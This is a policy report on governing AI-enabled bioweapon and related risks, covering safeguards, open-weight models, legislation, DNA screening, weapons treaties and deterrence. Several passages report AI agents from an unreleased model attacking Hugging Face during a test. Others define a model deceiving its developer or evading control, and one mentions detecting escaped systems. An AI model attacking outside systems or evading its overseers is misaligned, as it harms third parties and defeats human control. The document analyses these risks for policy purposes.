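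The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers misuse by people with legitimate access to a system. Someone who stole a model's weights, its trained parameters, could run the model without classifiers, vetting or the threat of a ban. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's protection of its weights still isn't designed to keep out hostile states. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it cited a RAND report on the strongest level of security, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. RAND called that level "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

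A developer can also withhold a model or delay its release. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests the company may have considered it too dangerous, or may have built it for internal work. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, though OpenAI has since released the model.

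Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it unless someone steals it, but the model can still do harm itself. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without a classifier. Of the measures above, only removing dangerous training data is likely to keep much of its effect, though a determined user can try to teach the model what was removed.

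The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on 3 December 2026, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could help meaningfully with known weapons. If the gap is similar in biology, which neither estimate measured, an open-weight model could match Mythos 5.1 between the end of 2026 and the spring of 2027.

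The case for restricting open-weight models is that their release is permanent. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can add a classifier the same day, but an open-weight developer can only warn people. A restriction could apply only to open models that would be dangerous with their safeguards removed, or it could delay their release until better defences exist.

Open models also have large benefits. Scientists can use them without applying to a foreign company, sending it confidential data, or having a classifier interrupt their work. Outside researchers can study how the models behave and test ways to make them safer, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Openness also prevents a few companies from deciding who may use a powerful technology. If one country restricts its own developers, people there can still download models from elsewhere.

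These arguments are convincing for the great majority of models, which would add little to anyone's ability to make a weapon. They are weaker for a model that would add a lot, because an attacker would be equally free of the company's control. The argument that people can already download something similar also becomes weaker over many releases, because small increases compound. If each of 20 releases made people 5 per cent more capable than the one before, they would end up about 2.65 times as capable as they were at the start.

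Before releasing Beam in November 2026, Reflection tested its abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, and compared it with Kimi K3 in a small human trial. It also tested the model for child safety and for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested Beam's resistance to manipulation and its tendency to cheat, and another, Irregular, tested its cyber abilities. Other outside testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, but Reflection lists no outside evaluation devoted to biological or chemical weapons. Such an evaluation would have been especially useful for an open-weight model, because its refusals may not last, so its underlying abilities matter more.

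### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

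Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This small effect is plausible because Anthropic's competitors can keep training models and its own researchers haven't stopped work. The estimate is of little use for judging the pause on releases, which may do more against misuse because it gives the filters time to catch up with the models. The six weeks could also help more than the forecasters estimated if Anthropic uses them to fix security problems that would otherwise remain in its next model.

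### Whether voluntary limits prevent harm

Voluntary limits probably prevent some harm. A resentful person with little training may give up when the most convenient chatbot refuses to help, and a classifier makes long, detailed assistance harder to get. The limits do less against a state or a patient group, which can look for weaknesses in them, steal a model or wait for an open-weight one to catch up. They mainly delay these attackers, perhaps by three to seven months if the lag in biology is similar to the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measured.

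Safeguards have some value even if they only delay misuse. Suppose AI could help half of non-experts synthesise influenza. Based on estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, withholding that help for six months would reduce the risk of an epidemic by about half a percentage point. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would avoid about 475 expected deaths. This assumes that the safeguards work completely until an equivalent open model appears, so it probably overstates their benefit.

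Anthropic's assessment of its voluntary policy is mixed. The policy pushed the company to build classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the company had hoped to use its capability thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act together, and this largely didn't happen because the test results were too ambiguous. A voluntary limit lasts only as long as the company is willing to maintain it. The time it provides is most useful if governments use it to strengthen protections that work whichever model an attacker has, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

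## Laws, treaties and controls on materials

Laws, treaties and controls on dangerous materials can bind everyone, unlike a developer's voluntary limits. As of December 2026, however, many of the measures written with AI in mind are still proposals.

### State and European rules on AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI as a tool and AI as an adversary in one definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

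- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish their risk assessments for new models and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

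The main objection is that each company writes the framework it has to follow, so a company with a weak framework can comply with the law and still be dangerous. The fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties and much less for the leading ones.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed its own law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) says all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, but notes that the federal government has opposed state rules because it fears they will hold back AI development.

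The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code requires those with the most capable models to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that don't sign it must satisfy the Act by other means. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. This makes its threat to a large developer far more credible than California's.

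### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work without a common standard to check against.

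An auditor could look for both kinds of danger, but a company that ignored the findings would break no law. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders to argue against relying on voluntary commitments, which it said "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves stronger state laws in place.

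### The three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. All three address both dangers, since the government could block a model for what it might help people do or for what it might do itself.

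| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model |
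| Status in December 2026 | Revised bill | Bill announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

FRONTIER began as a bipartisan attempt to replace state rules. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed an early draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the version introduced in July would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally joined it. The revised bill still lacks binding federal safety standards, the coalition's first demand.

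According to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, MONITOR would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Licensing means someone outside the company examines a model before the public can use it. It also gives officials a great deal of power over a valuable industry, and they could delay a useful model or favour one company over another.

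SAFE AI goes furthest, because it would require models to meet government safety standards and have evaluators test them even before a company used them internally. That would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim might not have to prove that the developer was careless. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

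In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, the proposal's only Republican backer, argues that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but the plan's biggest problem is that most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By then, today's models will probably be as dated as those in the Active Site trial are now.

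None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes rules for the company and its competitors. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The framework does not include chemical weapons, which SB 53 covers. Companies would also publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their best models and unredacted reports.

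The framework defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it against the developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no deaths or injuries and happened during a test, though the test was not designed to elicit deception. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI would have had to report it, and a reporting rule should settle such cases clearly.

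Anthropic listed several ways to block unsafe models but didn't choose among them. Under one, an agency could act if a company or its evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", but not on the agency's own assessment. Another would require the agency to go to court. These limits guard against officials who misuse their power, but they leave the agency dependent on evaluators. Anthropic suggested pooling the funding for evaluators and assigning them at random so that companies couldn't pick a lenient one.

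In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

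"Imminent" is a poor test for this kind of danger. If releasing a model added one percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise by 1,000 a year, but there would be a 99 per cent chance that the model caused no such epidemic in its first year. An agency would struggle to call that risk imminent, and by the time it could, someone might already have a weapon.

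In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic replied that the draft represented the proposals in its June framework, but that framework had not required a risk to be imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

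### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders checks whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous germ or toxin, and whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason for ordering it. If something looks wrong, the supplier can ask questions, refuse the order or tell the authorities. The check is the same whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook, and an AI agent that placed an order itself would face it too, so screening addresses both dangers.

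Most large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, and many belong to an industry consortium with a common standard. No American law requires every supplier to screen. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. Britain has published voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

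The stalled Senate bill that Panjabi described is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring screening. Suppliers that already screen would see little change, but their competitors could no longer save money by skipping screening. Anthropic's framework also calls for mandatory screening and would extend it to companies that make DNA synthesis machines for laboratories.

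Opponents of a mandate can point to the cost for small suppliers and the delay for researchers whose harmless orders set off an alarm. These are reasons to fund shared screening tools and set deadlines for answering queries, rather than leave screening optional. The chief executives of several AI companies support a mandate, but it would cost them little because another industry would do the work.

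Some other controls on materials are already mandatory. American laboratories must register with the government before holding the most dangerous germs and toxins, and staff who handle them undergo security checks. Anthropic's framework would apply enforceable safety standards to privately funded research too. An international treaty controls chemical weapons.

### The biological and chemical weapons conventions

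The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment for using them as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans member states from developing, making, holding, transferring or using chemical weapons. It also required members to destroy their existing chemical weapons, and they finished destroying all declared stocks in 2023.

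Both treaties define a weapon mainly by its purpose, not by a fixed list of substances, so a government that used AI to design a new nerve agent or germ as a weapon would already be breaking the law. In September, Amodei asked the Security Council for an agreement that AI must not build biological weapons. Such an agreement would add something only if it put new duties on governments or developers. Both treaties also require states to stop people under their jurisdiction from doing what the state itself may not do. They are less useful against AI as an adversary, because a treaty can't bind an AI system, but the controls they require could still hinder it.

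Only the chemical treaty has an inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The reason is partly technical. A military chemical programme usually needs large amounts of particular chemicals, so inspectors can compare a factory's stocks and records with what its government declared. A biological programme can start with a small sample, and its equipment may look the same as a vaccine maker's.

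Politics also helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and when states negotiated the convention soon afterwards, many governments doubted that such weapons had much military value. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built up Biopreparat. Governments began negotiating to add inspections in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The convention still has only a small support office.

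In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He didn't explain what the system would examine or who would run it. Such a system could compare the reports governments submit about their laboratories with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and flag discrepancies for experts to investigate.

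Software of this kind could save analysts a lot of time, but it would have difficulty determining whether research is for a weapon, which is the most important question. Anthropic couldn't tell this about the five scientists whose accounts it banned, even though it had records of how they had used Claude. A system that saw only publications and satellite images would usually have less information. Someone would also have to visit suspicious sites, and the convention has no inspectors to send.

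Software might help more with the American objection about secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could in principle examine a rival's AI project on site and report only whether it had kept to the agreed limits. A human inspector would remember any secrets seen there. The researchers call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspector's code.

### Deterrence and nonproliferation

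Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy based on past policy towards weapons of mass destruction. The strategy has no legal force, although governments already practise parts of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that races to build superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it could dominate them if it succeeds and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to race. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

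The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They prefer this to a voluntary worldwide pause because armies want the abilities a pause would forbid, and nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped.

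Deterrence is meant for states, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. They would treat AI chips like uranium. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, companies would protect their models' weights from theft, and developers would block harmful requests. Tracking chips is already difficult. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through another firm. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

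The nuclear comparison fails because mutual assured destruction is a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, while MAIM is a threat to strike first at a research project that hasn't attacked anyone. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a closer precedent, and Iraq responded by moving to a larger, secret weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, which didn't end Iran's nuclear programme.

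The penalties also differ. Even a small chance of national destruction can deter a government, but a state that only risks losing a data centre may take the chance. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and would be worth $1 trillion to the state if it succeeded. If only sabotage could stop it, the project is worth attempting unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. A rival could threaten a harsher response, such as a wider war, but it would then risk catastrophe itself.

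It is also much harder to tell when a state has crossed the line. A missile launch is a distinct event, but an AI system becomes dangerous gradually and in ways outsiders can't easily observe. In July OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking another company, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer. A government could misread a rival's project and start a conflict when the rival hadn't crossed the line.

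The proposal could still be useful. States may spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects even if no one recommends it, and agreed limits and inspections would then make accidents less likely. But MAIM is a weak basis for expecting stability because it lacks the certainty and clear limits that made nuclear deterrence work as well as it did.

### Layered defences

Several groups proposed combinations of measures in 2026, because no single safeguard stops every attacker. The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, so a policy can help by reducing any of the three. Its recommendations cover AI as both a tool and an adversary, and start with government expertise, so that officials don't have to rely on companies' assurances. It also recommends better testing, controls on models, human control of high-risk uses, AI for defenders, and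 preparation for when prevention fails.

Other proposals focus on biology. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for ending the threat from pandemics. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, medical treatments and ways to trace an outbreak to its source. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) focuses more on biological AI tools. It recommends filters for these tools and rewards for people who report safety flaws, along with better enforcement of existing controls on materials.

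Anthropic would add stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers and equipment that makes indoor air safer. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are a good investment even if nobody uses AI to make a weapon. Anthropic admits that plans for withstanding a loss of control are less developed, and suggests developing ways to detect and shut down systems that have escaped their developers' control.

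The most detailed plan is a RAND report from August, led by Steph Guerra. It covers only attacks that would cause at least about ten times as much harm as Covid-19, and it concentrates on preventing a release. Owens (2026) explains in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the report's nine measures manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. An AI company, a DNA supplier and a government agency might each see something that looks harmless on its own, so RAND wants them to pool their warnings.

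The main objection is that biology has advanced because scientists share their data, and restrictions could slow the search for cures. Guerra proposes tiers of access that would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. That would work for a well-known university, but a researcher at an obscure or foreign institution might have the same trouble biologists have had with Anthropic's vetted models.

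RAND's team sorted possible attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with science nearly as advanced as America's. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports the team's finding that attackers who are easy to disrupt can be hard to deter, and vice versa.

A lone attacker depends on other people's models, materials and laboratories, so companies and suppliers have many chances to refuse. The attacker may not care about punishment, though, especially if they expect to die. A state has its own scientists and laboratories and doesn't need permission, but it has a population, an economy and an army to lose. If four independent safeguards each stop half the attackers they apply to, an attacker who faces all four succeeds 1 time in 16. A state that faces only one succeeds half the time, and adding more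 safeguards that it can ignore wouldn't change that.

To deter a state from a biological attack, a government has to convince that state that others would identify the source of the outbreak and respond, or that the attack would achieve little. Disease surveillance and stockpiles therefore serve as both deterrence and preparation in RAND's plan. Tracing an outbreak to a laboratory takes specialists, reference samples and cooperation from other countries. Several of RAND's nine measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.
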